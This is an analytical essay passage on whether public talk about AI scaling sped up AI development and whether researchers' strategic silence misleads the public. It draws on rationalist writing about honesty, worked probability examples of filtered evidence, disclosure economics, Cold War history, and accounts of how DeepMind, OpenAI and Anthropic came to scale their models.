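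Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, criticised forecasts that extrapolate from METR's chart. He used data that OpenAI and Google had published on their own staff's AI use to argue that, in messy real work, AI systems could handle only much shorter tasks than these forecasts implied. He relied little on Anthropic's data because it was less detailed.

Anthropic let METR study its internal data from August to October 2026. METR published its report on 5 November, and Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) summarised it. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-defined tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. It thought the true figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times as fast, and guessed that the use of AI in research accounted for about 80% of the acceleration.

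Some of the evidence was much weaker, such as informal polls in which Anthropic's employees estimated that the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster. METR gave these answers little weight because the employees had put little effort into them and because speeding up one person's work doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount.

Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information from the report. METR said Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most useful, on the grounds that it could speed up other AI developers. The public therefore learned METR's conclusion without seeing many of the reasons for it. METR admitted that readers had to trust its judgement more than was ideal. Anthropic's justification resembles MIRI's in 2018, but a company also has a commercial reason to hide useful information from competitors, and outsiders can't tell how much each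 reason mattered.

The investigation still gave outsiders evidence they couldn't get by testing released models. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) pointed out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone looking only at public models could still argue that progress hadn't accelerated, apart from one jump. Results from unreleased models made that much harder to believe, and including them raised the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 times to 1.9 times. After reading the report, Cotra, who now works at METR, thought Anthropic had already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its own safety policy.

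Public tests might understate what the best AI systems can do. If time horizons double every 3.6 months and Kokotajlo's gap of 3 to 9 months between internal and public models still holds, the best internal model would have a time horizon roughly 1.8 to 5.7 times as long as the best public one's. Kokotajlo's gap was a guess about 2025, so the real difference may be smaller or larger.

### Evidence that measurements attract money

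The downside Christiano identifies, faster AI development, depends mostly on published measurements persuading people to invest, but there is little direct evidence that they do. Emery-Xu and colleagues described an older case in which a public achievement did increase investment. Before the Soviet Union launched the satellite Sputnik in October 1957, the American government knew about the Soviet programme but underestimated it. After the launch, President Eisenhower made the delayed American programme a priority, and the United States launched its own satellite four months later. But Sputnik was a rival's achievement that everyone could see, which makes it more like the release of ChatGPT than like a third party's test report.

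METR's report on Anthropic, a more direct comparison, appeared while the company was preparing to sell shares to the public. By 20 November Anthropic had completed what Newsroom America, summarising MIT Technology Review, called a blockbuster share offering. Investors may well have liked hearing that Anthropic's research was moving twice as fast. But they could also judge the company by its products and its own reports, and it had planned the sale before METR published, so the timing alone can't show whether the report brought in any extra money.

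In the dispute over secret training, one side expected internal results to help companies raise money, while the other thought investors already knew enough. Neither side gave an example of an investment that depended on a published measurement. Published measurements may affect a large fund, which can question a company's staff, differently from a small investor who relies on the news.

Measurements can also discourage investment. Christiano noted that AutoGPT, a program that turns a language model into an agent, became popular before such tools worked well. A careful test would have shown enthusiasts how often it failed. METR's results on judgement could disappoint an investor who expected AI to replace researchers soon. Publishing an accurate measurement is most likely to speed up AI when investors have been underestimating AI, which is also when governments and safety researchers most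 need the correction.

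## Does silence mislead the people who hear it?

A person can withhold that kind of correction and leave others with false beliefs without telling a single lie. Imagine a researcher in 2019 who privately accepts the scaling hypothesis and gives AGI an even chance of arriving within fifteen years. A journalist calls to ask whether AGI is near. If she thinks a frank answer would speed up AI, she has four ways to avoid giving one:

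- She can lie and say that she doesn't expect AGI this century.
- She can mislead by selection, for example by describing GPT-2's most embarrassing mistakes and leaving out everything that impressed her.
- She can refuse to answer and say that she doesn't discuss timelines.
- She can say nothing, by not returning the call.

Rationalists agree that the lie is wrong in nearly all circumstances. They disagree about how much an honest person may leave out.

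### Rules for honest speakers

Yudkowsky has long followed what he calls the wizard's code, after a novel by Ursula K. Le Guin in which wizards may withhold the truth but never say anything false. Under the code, he may not say something he believes is literally false if his listeners will probably go on thinking he means it. The code allows jokes, and it allows all of the researcher's four options except the lie, the only one that involves a false statement.

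In *Meta-Honesty* (2018), Yudkowsky looked for a more robust rule. He would lie to a Gestapo officer about Jews hiding in his attic, so the code couldn't be a complete account of honesty. The code is also easier for people who think quickly, because someone who feels terrible has to find a true but polite answer to "How are you?" He proposed instead that people be at least as honest as an unusually honest person, and answer truthfully when asked in what circumstances they would lie or mislead. He insisted that this gives nobody permission to lie. Anyone who lies should be willing to defend the lie in public as one that an honest person ought to tell.

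Under this rule, the journalist could ask the researcher whether she would hide a belief that AGI was near if she thought stating it would bring AGI nearer. She should admit that she would, and the journalist would then know not to infer much from her silence. But he has to think of the question first, and he has to keep it hypothetical, because Yudkowsky didn't want people to use such questions to extract particular secrets.

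Yudkowsky also considered the reply "I can neither confirm nor deny", which rationalists call Glomarization, after the *Glomar Explorer*, a ship that the CIA wouldn't discuss. The reply works only if people also give it when they have nothing to hide. A navy can do this when anyone asks which submarines carry nuclear weapons, but a private person who did it for every subject that could touch on a secret would answer almost no questions. A researcher who wants to protect her timelines this way has to refuse all questions about them, even in years when her honest answer would be unremarkable.

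People who keep quiet may judge themselves too kindly. *The surprising costs of silence*, a paper Yudkowsky discussed, reported seven experiments with 3,883 participants. People conveying information often thought it more ethical to leave some out than to tell a well-meant lie. People receiving it often thought the opposite, because they cared more about whether the deception helped or harmed them. The economist Robin Hanson, who had pointed Yudkowsky to the paper, concluded that people should mention every relevant issue even if they have to lie about it. Yudkowsky couldn't accept that in daily life, but he conceded that his own code might only be letting him feel ethical.

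The experiments were about lies that help the listener, while people who keep quiet about AI hope to protect everyone. Still, a student who spends five years on the wrong research topic because nobody told them about scaling has some reason to feel wronged.

Zack Davis, another LessWrong writer, thought that Yudkowsky had focused on the wrong part of honesty. In *Firming Up Not-Lying Around Its Edge-Cases Is Less Broadly Useful* (2019), he argued that people seldom need to lie outright because they can nearly always find true statements that have the same effect. He borrowed an example from Ayn Rand's novel *Atlas Shrugged*, in which a government institute tries to discredit a new metal by announcing that a crack may possibly appear after heavy use. Davis imagined the scientist who drafted the announcement after the metal had passed every test. The scientist checks each sentence, finds it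 literally true, and feels his integrity is intact.

Davis compared such rules to trying to fix a badly designed AI by banning one harmful action, after which the AI picks the most similar action still allowed. He feared that a person with strong reasons to deceive would respond to the wizard's code by becoming very good at deceiving without lying. Neither writer tested this guess about psychology, and Davis admitted that he had no better theory of honesty.

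He granted that the code limits what an enemy can do. It would also help the journalist, who could at least trust that GPT-2 had made the mistakes the researcher described. But the journalist's readers want to know when AGI will arrive, and a list of genuine mistakes can mislead them about that.

### How true statements mislead

LessWrong's *Filtered Evidence* page defines filtered evidence as evidence that someone selected because it supports or opposes a hypothesis. Yudkowsky explained how to reason about it in *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?* (2007), eleven years before he wrote about meta-honesty. His example is a coin that lands heads either two-thirds or one-third of the time, with both equally likely. Somebody flips it ten times and truthfully reports that the fourth, sixth and ninth flips were heads. The chance that the coin favours heads could then be almost anything, because it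 depends on how the speaker chose which flips to report.

In *Heads I Win, Tails?—Never Heard of Her* (2019), Davis describes a speaker who sees ten flips of a biased coin and truthfully reports three heads. The coin is equally likely at the start to favour heads or tails. Each head doubles the odds that it favours heads, and each tail halves them. If the speaker had planned to report those three flips whatever they showed, the odds are 8 to 1, or about 89%. If the speaker reports every head and no tails, the other seven flips must have been tails, and the odds are 8 to 128, or about 6%. A listener who wrongly assumes the first rule will therefore be 89% confident that the coin favours heads when the probability is about 6%, even though all three reports were true.

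Public debate about AI can work the same way. Suppose there are ten arguments about whether AGI is near, all independent and equally strong. Five of them count against it, and each of these halves the odds. The other five count in favour, and each doubles the odds. Sceptics publish their five arguments, while the people who know the other five keep quiet because they fear speeding up AI. An outsider who starts at even odds and takes the published debate at face value will arrive at

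(1/2)^5 = 1/32

which is a probability of about 3%. All ten arguments together would have cancelled out and left the outsider at 50%.

An outsider who suspects that some arguments are missing still has to guess how many. Three missing arguments would put the probability at 20%, and seven would put it at 80%.

Nobody in this example has been dishonest, even by Davis's standards. The sceptics published what they believed, and the believers made no selective statements. The evidence is one-sided because only the sceptics chose to speak.

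Reading more won't help the outsider either. Davis pointed out that listeners can notice when one selective reporter's reports differ from everyone else's. But when many well-meaning people leave out the same things for the same reason, their reports all agree, so an outsider who reads fifty sceptics instead of five will probably find the same arguments again.

Davis was mainly worried about political pressure. In his model, a community punishes members who report too many facts that seem to favour its opponents. Of the nine facts that bear on a decision, three favour the community's side, three favour its opponents and three are neutral. Each honest member can safely mention only one of the three unwelcome facts, but different members choose different ones, so people hear all three, though a third as often as the others. Davis scored the resulting decision by how evenly the facts circulated.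 Full discussion scored 3.17, honest members who limited themselves to one unwelcome fact scored 3.03, and partisans who suppressed every unwelcome fact scored 2.58. He warned readers that he had made up the assumptions.

This is fairly good news for people who keep quiet because they fear punishment, since small acts of candour add up. But it also makes silence less effective for people trying to keep a dangerous idea from spreading. If ten believers in scaling each reveal a different small part of the argument, an AI company can put the parts together.

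Outsiders who learn about filtering may also overcorrect. Yudkowsky warned against dismissing every unwelcome argument because someone selected it. People who already know the best arguments for their own side have no reason to assume there are more. So a researcher who has heard all the private arguments for short timelines should give the five sceptical ones full weight, while an outsider who has heard only one side has good reason to be wary.

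### Giving only some of the reasons

Vaniver had worried about giving three of his five reasons for privacy, because listeners might think they had heard everything. Commenters on Yudkowsky's 2007 essay *What Evidence Filtered Evidence* had discussed a similar problem. They imagined a clever arguer who is paid to persuade you that a particular box contains a diamond. The arguer tells no lies but mentions only favourable signs. Yudkowsky said that his confidence would rise with each point the arguer made, then drop sharply when the arguer stopped, because that would rule out any further points. Another participant asked what to think if lightning killed the arguer after one sentence. An interruption reveals almost nothing about how many good points remained, so it should hardly change the listener's mind.

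A speaker who stops early to protect a secret may still have arguments left, but listeners will usually think she has run out. *Filtered data for a belief can rationally push you away*, a note on Branwen's website, makes a related point with a statistical model. When people expect to hear the best case for a claim, a weak argument for it can rationally make them doubt the claim more.

Suppose the researcher gives the journalist one weak argument for short timelines, which favours them by 3 to 2. The journalist thinks that an expert would have a strong argument 80% of the time if AGI were near and 10% of the time if it weren't, and that she would use it if she had one. The absence of a strong argument then multiplies the odds by 20/90, or 2/9. From even odds, the result is

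3/2 × 2/9 = 1/3

which is a probability of 25%. The journalist has heard an argument that AGI is near and become less inclined to believe it. If the researcher had said that she was holding back her best argument, he would have had no reason to count its absence against her.

### What a listener should infer from silence

Silence can mislead even when nobody has published any arguments. Suppose a listener gives a 30% chance that a certain insider has strong evidence that AGI is near. An insider without such evidence always stays silent. If an insider with the evidence speaks with probability q, then after hearing nothing the listener should give the evidence a probability of

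0.3(1 − q) / (1 − 0.3q)

Silence lowers the listener's estimate from 30% to about 4% if the listener thinks that insiders with evidence speak 90% of the time, but only to about 28% if the listener knows that they speak just 10% of the time.

If 300 of 1,000 insiders have the evidence and only 10% of those 300 speak, 970 insiders are silent and 270 of them are withholding evidence. A listener who knows that only 10% speak correctly expects 28% of the silent insiders to have evidence. A listener who assumes that 90% would speak expects only about 4%, or 40 people, and so misses about 230.

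If insiders announce a policy of silence, listeners therefore know less but stay calibrated. They learn of only 30 of the 300 insiders who have evidence, but they assign the correct probability that each of the others has it. If insiders hide the policy, those probabilities are wrong too, and the insiders whom listeners most trust to speak up mislead them most by staying silent.

Listeners can also make the opposite mistake. If insiders really speak 90% of the time but the listener has heard rumours of great secrecy, the listener will stay at 28% when the right answer is 4%. People who hint at secrets they don't have can cause this error. Taylor suspected something close to this was happening around MIRI.

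The same arithmetic affects how much weight to give Taylor's complaints. People with short timelines hadn't published their reasons, but this was weak evidence that they had none, because many had said they thought publishing was dangerous. Their failure to win bets on what AI would do next was stronger evidence. People can usually bet without revealing a method, so fear of speeding up AI does less to explain the lack of winning bets.

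Yudkowsky's *Meta-Honesty* says that people should explain, if asked, when they would mislead others. Davis wanted people who filter their evidence to tell listeners how they do it, rather than assume that everyone already knows, and he summed this up as "blatant cherry-picking is the best kind". The example favours Davis, because a listener who thinks that insiders nearly always speak up has no reason to ask whether they would stay silent, and so may never get an honest answer.

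Following Davis's advice can be risky when an idea is dangerous, because explaining a silence can give competitors a clue. Announcing a general policy, as MIRI did in 2018, reveals less, and so does saying only how much of the case for a forecast is private. After MIRI's announcement, outsiders could no longer assume that MIRI had discovered nothing in a year when it published no papers.

### Why silence can give a secret away

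In the example, insiders without strong evidence never spoke, so silence could only reassure the listener. Economists have studied what happens when people with good news want to share it. *What the Seller Won't Tell You* (Milgrom, 2008) describes a hypothetical furnace salesman with a chart that makes one model look cheap to own. A sensible buyer wonders what the other charts look like.

Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom had shown in separate papers in 1981 how far this suspicion can go. Suppose sellers know the quality of their goods on a scale from 1 to 10, with each value equally common. They can prove it at no cost or keep quiet, but they can't lie. If everyone kept quiet, buyers would pay for average quality, which is 5.5. Sellers with quality 6 or more would do better to prove it. Buyers would then know that silent sellers had 5 or less, with an average of 3, so sellers with 4 and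 5 would speak up too. This continues until only sellers with quality 1 have nothing to gain by speaking, so buyers can infer that a silent seller's goods have quality 1.

Unlike a salesman, a researcher who fears speeding up AI would happily publish good evidence that AGI is far away, since it might calm a race. If people know that she has studied the question and she still says nothing, they may conclude that she found something alarming. Suppose that half of the insiders without strong evidence say publicly that they have seen nothing to worry about, while insiders with strong evidence still speak only 10% of the time. An insider's silence then raises the listener's probability that she has strong evidence from 30% to about 44%.

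Ronald Dye, an accounting theorist, found an important exception in 1985. People can hide bad news if others aren't sure they have any news. Suppose half the sellers don't know the quality of their own goods and so have to stay silent. Sellers with quality 4 or less can hide among them, and buyers will pay a silent seller the price of goods of quality 4.6 or so. Sellers with quality 5 or more still do better by proving their quality.

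Most AI researchers in 2019 had no secret evidence about timelines, and many had hardly thought about the question, so the few who did have such evidence could stay silent without giving that away. It is easier to draw a conclusion from the silence of someone famous for thinking about timelines, and easier still from the silence of someone who used to discuss them and then stopped. Flyorov could draw a conclusion from the silence of American physicists in 1942 because they had been publishing on fission until shortly before.

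In practice, people draw weaker conclusions from silence than the theory predicts. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) tested this in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* with a simple game in which one player could reveal private information to another. Informed players revealed the information when it was favourable and withheld it when it wasn't. Many of the other players trusted silence too much unless they got repeated feedback, and the players who withheld information predicted this fairly accurately. A VoxEU column about the experiment urged policymakers to help customers understand what silence means.

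A laboratory game can't show how people interpret silence about AI, but it helps to separate two dangers. When insiders rarely speak, a listener who infers nothing from their silence stays at 30%, close to the correct 28%. The same habit causes a much larger error in a one-sided debate, where someone who never asks which arguments are missing will read five sceptical ones and end up near 3%. Listeners also get little feedback, because AGI will arrive at most once.

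### What the Soviets inferred from the Space Shuttle

Historians broadly support the 2019 commenter's story that the Soviet Union copied the Space Shuttle because the American claim of savings was implausible, but they correct the best-known version of the story.

That version involves a 1976 study by Dmitry Okhotsimsky and Yuri Sikharulidze, two mathematicians at a Soviet institute. According to The Space Review's *Target Moscow* (2020), they calculated that the Shuttle would offer no major savings over ordinary rockets and had no advantage in orbit. Its wings helped only in the atmosphere, where they would let it return to California after one orbit. The mathematicians concluded that it could dive over Moscow, drop a nuclear bomb and fly home. They didn't explain how it would release the bomb, although its cargo bay doors were on top and couldn't open during the descent.

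Veterans of the Soviet space programme later said this study had persuaded the leadership to build the Soviet shuttle, Buran. But the government approved Buran on 17 February 1976, according to The Space Review's *Target Moscow (part 2)*, and the institute's director didn't sign the study until 24 March. The historian Asif Siddiqi thought the study had helped to justify a decision the leadership had already made.

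The inference seems to have been real, and other people had made it too. Yuri Mozzhorin, who ran the country's leading space research institute, recalled that the Americans had been launching less than 150 tons a year and now planned to launch 1,770. His institute's studies found no savings, so he concluded that the programme had a military goal. The decree approving Buran doesn't name the American Shuttle, but the first aim it lists is to counter an adversary's military use of space. According to The Space Review, most of this history comes from memoirs, and nobody knows exactly when Mozzhorin's institute did its calculations.

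The Soviet analysts were right that the official explanation made no economic sense, but they disagreed about what the Americans were hiding. The two mathematicians expected a bomber. Sikharulidze, an expert on how spacecraft re-enter the atmosphere, found the Shuttle's purpose in its re-entry. Mozzhorin's institute expected the Americans to test laser weapons in orbit. Cathleen Lewis, a Smithsonian curator, told National Geographic about Soviet speculation that the Shuttle would capture or destroy satellites. The Pentagon did plan to use the Shuttle, but according to The Space Review, the official explanation made no economic sense mainly because the Americans had deceived themselves about the cost.

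This record casts doubt on the commenter's suggestion that the Soviets could have worked out a real secret use by asking what the Americans knew. Rivals can infer from an unexplained decision that a reason exists without learning what it is. If a company in 2019 had suddenly bought far more computers than its products needed, a competitor might have worked out that it was betting on scaling, but might equally have suspected a new algorithm or a military contract.

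The case also complicates the view that openness calms rivals. The United States had published a lot about the Shuttle's civilian purpose, including an agreement for Europeans to build a laboratory that would fly in its cargo bay. The two mathematicians treated the civilian missions as a cover. Information reassures a rival only if the rival believes it, and one claim that a simple calculation contradicts can discredit the rest.

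### The researcher's choices in 2019

The researcher's lie is hard to defend under any of these rules. *Meta-Honesty* allows for extraordinary cases, such as hiding a fugitive, in which someone has to conceal that a secret exists. But she can protect the argument for scaling without inventing a date, by refusing to discuss it. A lie would also make every later warning she gave less credible, since the public would know that she says false things about AI when she thinks it is for their own good.

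If she talks only about GPT-2's mistakes, she obeys the wizard's code but still misleads the journalist, who thinks he is hearing her overall opinion. The broader wording of Yudkowsky's newer rule would require her to admit this if he asked whether she ever misleads people about timelines, while Davis's advice would require her to raise it herself. She could say in one sentence that in public she discusses only the weaknesses of current systems. The journalist could then use her examples without mistaking them for a forecast.

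A researcher who refuses to discuss timelines with a journalist is being honest, and how much her refusal reveals depends on her past behaviour. If she has always refused, or everyone at her institute does, the journalist learns very little. If she told another reporter in 2017 that AGI was a lifetime away, a refusal in 2019 suggests that she has changed her mind. She might then do better to give a date and withhold her reasons, since the journalist can already tell roughly which way her views have moved.

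Ignoring the call is the hardest choice to judge. The journalist will probably quote the sceptics who did answer, and his readers will see a one-sided set of arguments. Her share of the blame is small if dozens of other people could have made the case for scaling, but if they all reason this way, nobody will make it.

Her position also matters. If she is a graduate student, nobody expects her to warn the newspapers, so her silence doesn't mislead readers. If she runs an organisation that exists to warn people about AI, readers will reasonably assume that she would say something if she thought AGI might be fifteen years away, so she would have to tell them that she might stay silent.

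## Did public talk about scaling speed up AI development?

The researcher who dodges the journalist's question leaves his readers worse informed so that AI won't arrive sooner. She gains something from this only if talk about scaling really does speed up AI. The claim at issue is that public discussion, mainly on forums such as LessWrong, persuaded researchers or executives to accept the scaling hypothesis, and that they then built larger models sooner than they would have otherwise. For this to be true, four things must have happened:

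- Someone with influence over a laboratory's plans read the discussion, or heard about it from someone who had.
- The discussion changed that person's mind. People who already believed in scaling don't count, and neither do people whom a published paper was about to convince.
- That person got the laboratory to act, which took money, chips and engineers as well as belief.
- Larger models then appeared earlier than they would have, and didn't just come from a different company.

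It is very hard to show that people at AI companies would have done anything differently without LessWrong, though it is fairly easy to show that they read it.

### The exchange of October 2021

When Taylor wrote in October 2021 that someone had talked her out of a blog post on timelines, a reader asked whether anyone actually believed such a post could make AI come sooner. The reader had a strong intuition that public discussion among rationalists and safety researchers was very unlikely to have a noticeable effect, but could help safety researchers reason about a question that mattered a lot to their work. The reader expected the same of most other AGI topics.

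A second commenter replied, "I kind of believe this, but it's not a huge effect." The commenter thought that discussion of short timelines had some influence on research into scaling laws, which had some influence on OpenAI's decision to scale up its models aggressively, and that this decision sped up progress "by a decent amount". The commenter found this plausible because the community was so close to some of the world's best AI labs, but still guessed that public discussion did more good than harm.

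Someone else thought the worry made sense in 2017 but not in 2021, when it was too late to prevent the harm. The second commenter disagreed, arguing that most AI companies still weren't taking the scaling hypothesis seriously, so further discussion could bring in more of them and attract more researchers to work on scaling. Another participant also said there might still be further harm to prevent.

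The two sides ended up fairly close. The commenter who thought public discussion had sped up AI development accepted that one more post would make little difference, but had come to think that a substantial number of important people in AI followed LessWrong. In the commenter's view, all the discussion together had done enough harm to be worth worrying about, but probably not enough to outweigh its benefits. The commenter wouldn't have called someone crazy for reaching the opposite conclusion.

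Nobody in the exchange named a researcher whom a post had persuaded, or a decision that would have been different without the posts. The second commenter seems to have known the community well, but their account is an impression that outsiders can't easily check.

Kaplan and colleagues published their scaling laws in January 2020, so only earlier talk could have influenced their research. That rules out Branwen's essay and everything LessWrong users wrote about GPT-3, which include the clearest public arguments for scaling. It leaves earlier talk about short timelines, some of it private. Taylor remembered such talk at a conference in 2017, and some of the people worried about AI, such as Christiano, worked at OpenAI. If the influence passed between colleagues, a rule against posting about scaling wouldn't have stopped it.

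### A prediction that failed

*Are we in an AI overhang?* offers a rough test of whether public talk about scaling sped up AI development. The July 2020 post, which led to the LessWrong discussion of overhangs, made a case for scaling that any executive could follow. The author estimated that GPT-3 cost about $5 million for computing and perhaps $10 million for labour, while Google, Amazon and Microsoft together spent very roughly $100 billion a year on research and capital investment. The author concluded that one of them could spend $1 billion on a model 100 times larger without much strain, and feared that GPT-3 would trigger projects of that size at Google, Facebook and similar companies, "with timelines measured in months".

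The author considered the obstacles and thought most of them could be overcome. Text was plentiful, and running a finished model would still be cheap compared with paying people. Getting enough chips looked harder. GPT-3 had used the equivalent of about 1% of Nvidia's quarterly sales to data centres, so a model 100 times larger might need a whole quarter's supply, and several companies couldn't all get that much at once.

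Many people read the post on Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers. One reader had been uneasy about publicising Branwen's comment about Google, but it spread too, because Michael Nielsen, a physicist and writer, shared it on Twitter.

Asked why the risk of promoting the post had seemed small, the LessWrong moderator who recommended it gave several reasons:

- Open conversation about an overhang would help people coordinate. The view was already fairly common in machine learning, so keeping it from a few more people would achieve little, while a good summary could create common knowledge.
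- The post stressed safety more than whatever post would eventually replace it was likely to.
- Promotion would mostly send it to people who cared about safety. It had already spread elsewhere, so holding it back would mainly hinder them.

The last reason is the strongest because it accounts for what would have happened if nobody had promoted the post. The claim that the view was already common is weaker. Branwen thought rival laboratories didn't believe in scaling, and if he was right, the people who approved large budgets may not have shared a view that was common among engineers. Another participant wondered how many people inside Google could approve even $15 million.

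Nine months later, a reader pointed out that although some new models had many more parameters than GPT-3, no public project had used close to 100 times as much computation. The author agreed that "reality has substantially undershot my fears", called the post "shrill" and regretted not making more concrete predictions. The author still thought a model ten times larger had a substantial chance of appearing within 18 months of the post, but that a hundredfold increase was very unlikely.

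The author's explanation was that GPT-3 had made them drop everything to work on AI safety, and they had assumed that other people would react almost as strongly. But the author knew of nobody else who had done the same, even among people who should have been receptive. Convincing the people who controlled large budgets was "apparently much harder than I thought", and the author was "not unhappy" about it.

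If a good argument on a forum could quickly start a race, this post was more likely than most to do it. It didn't, which is evidence against the idea that executives needed only a clear explanation to spend a billion dollars. This failure is more informative than success would have been, because if a huge project had appeared that winter, most people would reasonably have credited GPT-3, and nobody could have said how much the post contributed.

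But the test has limits. There is no record of whether any executive who could have started such a project read the post. Nine months is also a short time to buy chips and train a model, and companies don't announce everything they build. For example, the author couldn't have counted DeepMind's Gopher, which existed by December 2020 but wasn't announced until a year later. Gopher had only 1.6 times as many parameters as GPT-3, though, far short of 100 times.

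The money did eventually arrive. In *The AI people have been right a lot*, Matthews (2026) wrote that investment in AI infrastructure was on track to reach $650–700 billion in 2026. A 2020 post could have contributed to this slowly, by changing the beliefs of engineers who later became managers. The failed prediction is much stronger evidence against a fast, large effect than against a slow, small one.

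### What convinced the other laboratories

Ben Cottier of Rethink Priorities, a research organisation linked to effective altruism, studied GPT-3 and eight similar models to estimate what sped up the copying of GPT-3. His *Understanding the diffusion of large language models* concludes that DeepMind and Google already had the engineers, data and computing power for such a model, but seemed to lack the insight that large language models were very useful and that the benefits of scaling them up were predictable.

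This finding supports the people who wanted to keep quiet, because if belief was what had been missing, anything that spread it could have mattered. But Cottier traced the belief mainly to GPT-3. The biggest accelerating factor in his cases was publicity about what the model could do, followed by donated computing and free software for training large models.

Cottier's best guess was that knowing about GPT-3 sped up DeepMind's and Google's work on larger language models by six months, with a 90% chance that the true figure lay between 1 and 18 months (Cottier, 2022, *Drivers of large language model diffusion*). He couldn't tell whether the speed-up came from inside knowledge, the GPT-3 paper or the excitement that followed. The excitement grew most when people began posting demonstrations made with OpenAI's trial service on Twitter, some time after the paper appeared.

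DeepMind might have scaled up fairly soon even without public talk about scaling. Geoffrey Irving, a safety researcher who moved there from OpenAI in October 2019, told Cottier that members of the Gopher team began scaling up language models for AI safety research soon after he arrived. GPT-3 then gave the work "an organizational push".

Cottier also estimated how far ahead of expectations GPT-3 had been. He combined three guesses about how much later people would have expected a model trained with that much computation:

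| Basis for the guess | Delay (months) | Weight | Contribution (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average trend in training computation | 25 | 30% | 7.5 |
| Same trend, allowing for unusually expensive models | 2 | 50% | 1.0 |
| One language-model researcher's judgement | 12 | 20% | 2.4 |

The total is about 11 months. More than two-thirds of it comes from the average trend. Cottier thought this trend probably gave too late a date because it described typical models rather than the most expensive ones. In the guess he trusted most, GPT-3 was only two months early. If that is right, rivals were close behind and an essay could not have saved them much time.

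OpenAI seems to have worried about this. Cottier estimates that it held back the GPT-3 paper for about four months. A senior member of the company described the wait as nerve-racking because another group might publish first.

Cottier's six months can also help put a rough size on the effect of an essay. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a forum essay has a 50% chance of reaching someone influential at a large laboratory, a 5% chance of converting that person, and a 40% chance that the convert can change the laboratory's plans. The chance of all three is

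0.5 × 0.05 × 0.4 = 0.01

If the essay has a 1% chance of bringing the laboratory's work forward by six months, as much as GPT-3 may have, the expected acceleration is about two days. The sceptic of October 2021 could fairly call that negligible, but someone who thinks every day of preparation matters could call it a real loss, even if Christiano was right that some of the lost time comes back later.

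Branwen judged in 2022 that DeepMind and Google had both moved enormously towards scaling since GPT-3. He attributed the shift to results that kept coming in, without crediting his own arguments. He had more reason than most people to claim credit, so his explanation is useful evidence about what changed minds.

ChatGPT had a different effect, because it threatened the other companies' business. Rosa Del Mar (2026) summarised an interview with Sebastian Mallaby, the biographer of Demis Hassabis. According to Mallaby, the release made the competition feel like war to Hassabis, who described OpenAI as having "parked the tanks on our front lawn". DeepMind and Anthropic had been reluctant to release chatbots that might insult people or make things up, and OpenAI's rivals thought it had behaved unfairly. Hassabis already knew that large models worked, because DeepMind had built Gopher, but ChatGPT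 made it more urgent for him to compete.

*Just Pivot to AI* claims that Meta's researchers weren't convinced until ChatGPT, which is probably too strong, since Meta had published a replica of GPT-3 six months earlier. *Timeline of AI safety*, an online chronology, also dates the AI "arms race" to ChatGPT's release. ChatGPT was a working product that reached executives, investors and customers at the same time, which no technical argument had done.

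### Yudkowsky and the founding of DeepMind and OpenAI

The evidence of rationalist influence is much better for the years before the debate over GPT-3. On 3 February 2023, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that Yudkowsky had "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else". Altman credited him with interesting many people in AGI, helping DeepMind get funded when AGI was far outside respectable opinion, and being "critical in the decision to start openai". Smoking Robot (2023) reproduced the post and interpreted it as a retort to a critic.

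Altman was in a good position to know why he helped start OpenAI. He may also have enjoyed telling Yudkowsky, who considered AGI deadly, that Yudkowsky had done more than anyone to bring it about. The remark doesn't explain how Yudkowsky influenced the decision. Other accounts, including Alton's *The end is nigh*, repeat the remark but cite no second witness.

In 2010, Yudkowsky introduced DeepMind's founders to the venture capitalist Peter Thiel, who became an early backer, according to DT Next's *DoomsdAI*. Thiel was already a donor to Yudkowsky's institute. Another early investor, Jaan Tallinn, was one of the rationalists' most important donors. In *How Peter Thiel's Relationship With Eliezer Yudkowsky Launched the AI Revolution*, Hagey (2025) also described Yudkowsky's ideas as an inspiration to one of DeepMind's founders.

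McGill (2025), in *How Thiel, Altman, and Yudkowsky Scripted a Self-Fulfilling Intelligence*, paraphrased Hagey as reporting that OpenAI researchers read LessWrong. Greg Brockman, one of OpenAI's founders, had run a reading group on it at the payments company Stripe. This account is second-hand, but it fits the 2021 commenter's belief that important people in AI were paying attention.

So rationalists probably did help two leading laboratories come into existence, but they did it through introductions, money and the general idea that AGI was possible and extremely important. Arguments for scaling language models had little to do with it. VC Cafe's *Impressions from Sam Altman's talk in London* (2023), a set of notes from a talk in May 2023, reports Altman saying that OpenAI wasn't thinking about large language models in 2018. That can't be literally true of the whole company, which released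 the first GPT in June 2018, but it suggests that language models weren't central to its plans three years after its founding.

The case for strategic silence is harder to make if the community's warnings about AGI sped up its development. Keeping quiet about scaling would then not have been enough. Yudkowsky would have had to keep quiet about the danger itself, and then nobody could have prepared for it.

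Founding OpenAI could also have sped up AI development by creating competition. Hoffman argued in *OpenAI makes humanity less safe* that DeepMind once had a comfortable lead and could have taken its time over anything really dangerous, until OpenAI became a credible rival. Others have replied that AGI would otherwise have come from finance or from large technology companies with less interest in safety. Both arguments depend on what would have happened without OpenAI.

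A sceptic writing in 2023 thought that people worried about AI had greatly overestimated how well known they were. The sceptic said that Nvidia, the big technology companies and most academics had never tried to avoid a race, and described recently meeting a very knowledgeable student, four years into a doctorate, who had to ask what "alignment" meant. The two accounts are compatible, because a community can be unknown to most of a field and still know the few people who start its most important companies.

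### The 2026 essay and the argument around it

Matthews, a journalist who now works for the funder once called Open Philanthropy, wrote his essay as an apology. After attending an effective altruism conference in 2015, he had dismissed its concern with AI as speculative. By 2026 he thought the people he met there had been right about how important AI would become.

In *Maybe it was worse to be right about AI* (henryaj, 2026), a blogger replied to him, accepting that they had been right but suggesting that being right had led some of them to build what they feared. The blogger gave two examples. Christiano and Dario Amodei, who worked together at OpenAI, helped invent a way of training models on people's judgements of the models' answers. They intended it as safety research, but it also turned language models into useful assistants. A small group of effective altruists also worked out scaling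 laws early, which made it much less risky to spend hundreds of millions of dollars on training.

The essay's best evidence is an account by the journalist Karen Hao of Amodei's time at OpenAI. Microsoft was about to deliver a computer with 10,000 Nvidia chips, and Amodei wanted to use all of them for one language model. Many of his colleagues doubted it would work or preferred to scale up gradually, but other leaders supported him and he got his way. He later left to help found Anthropic.

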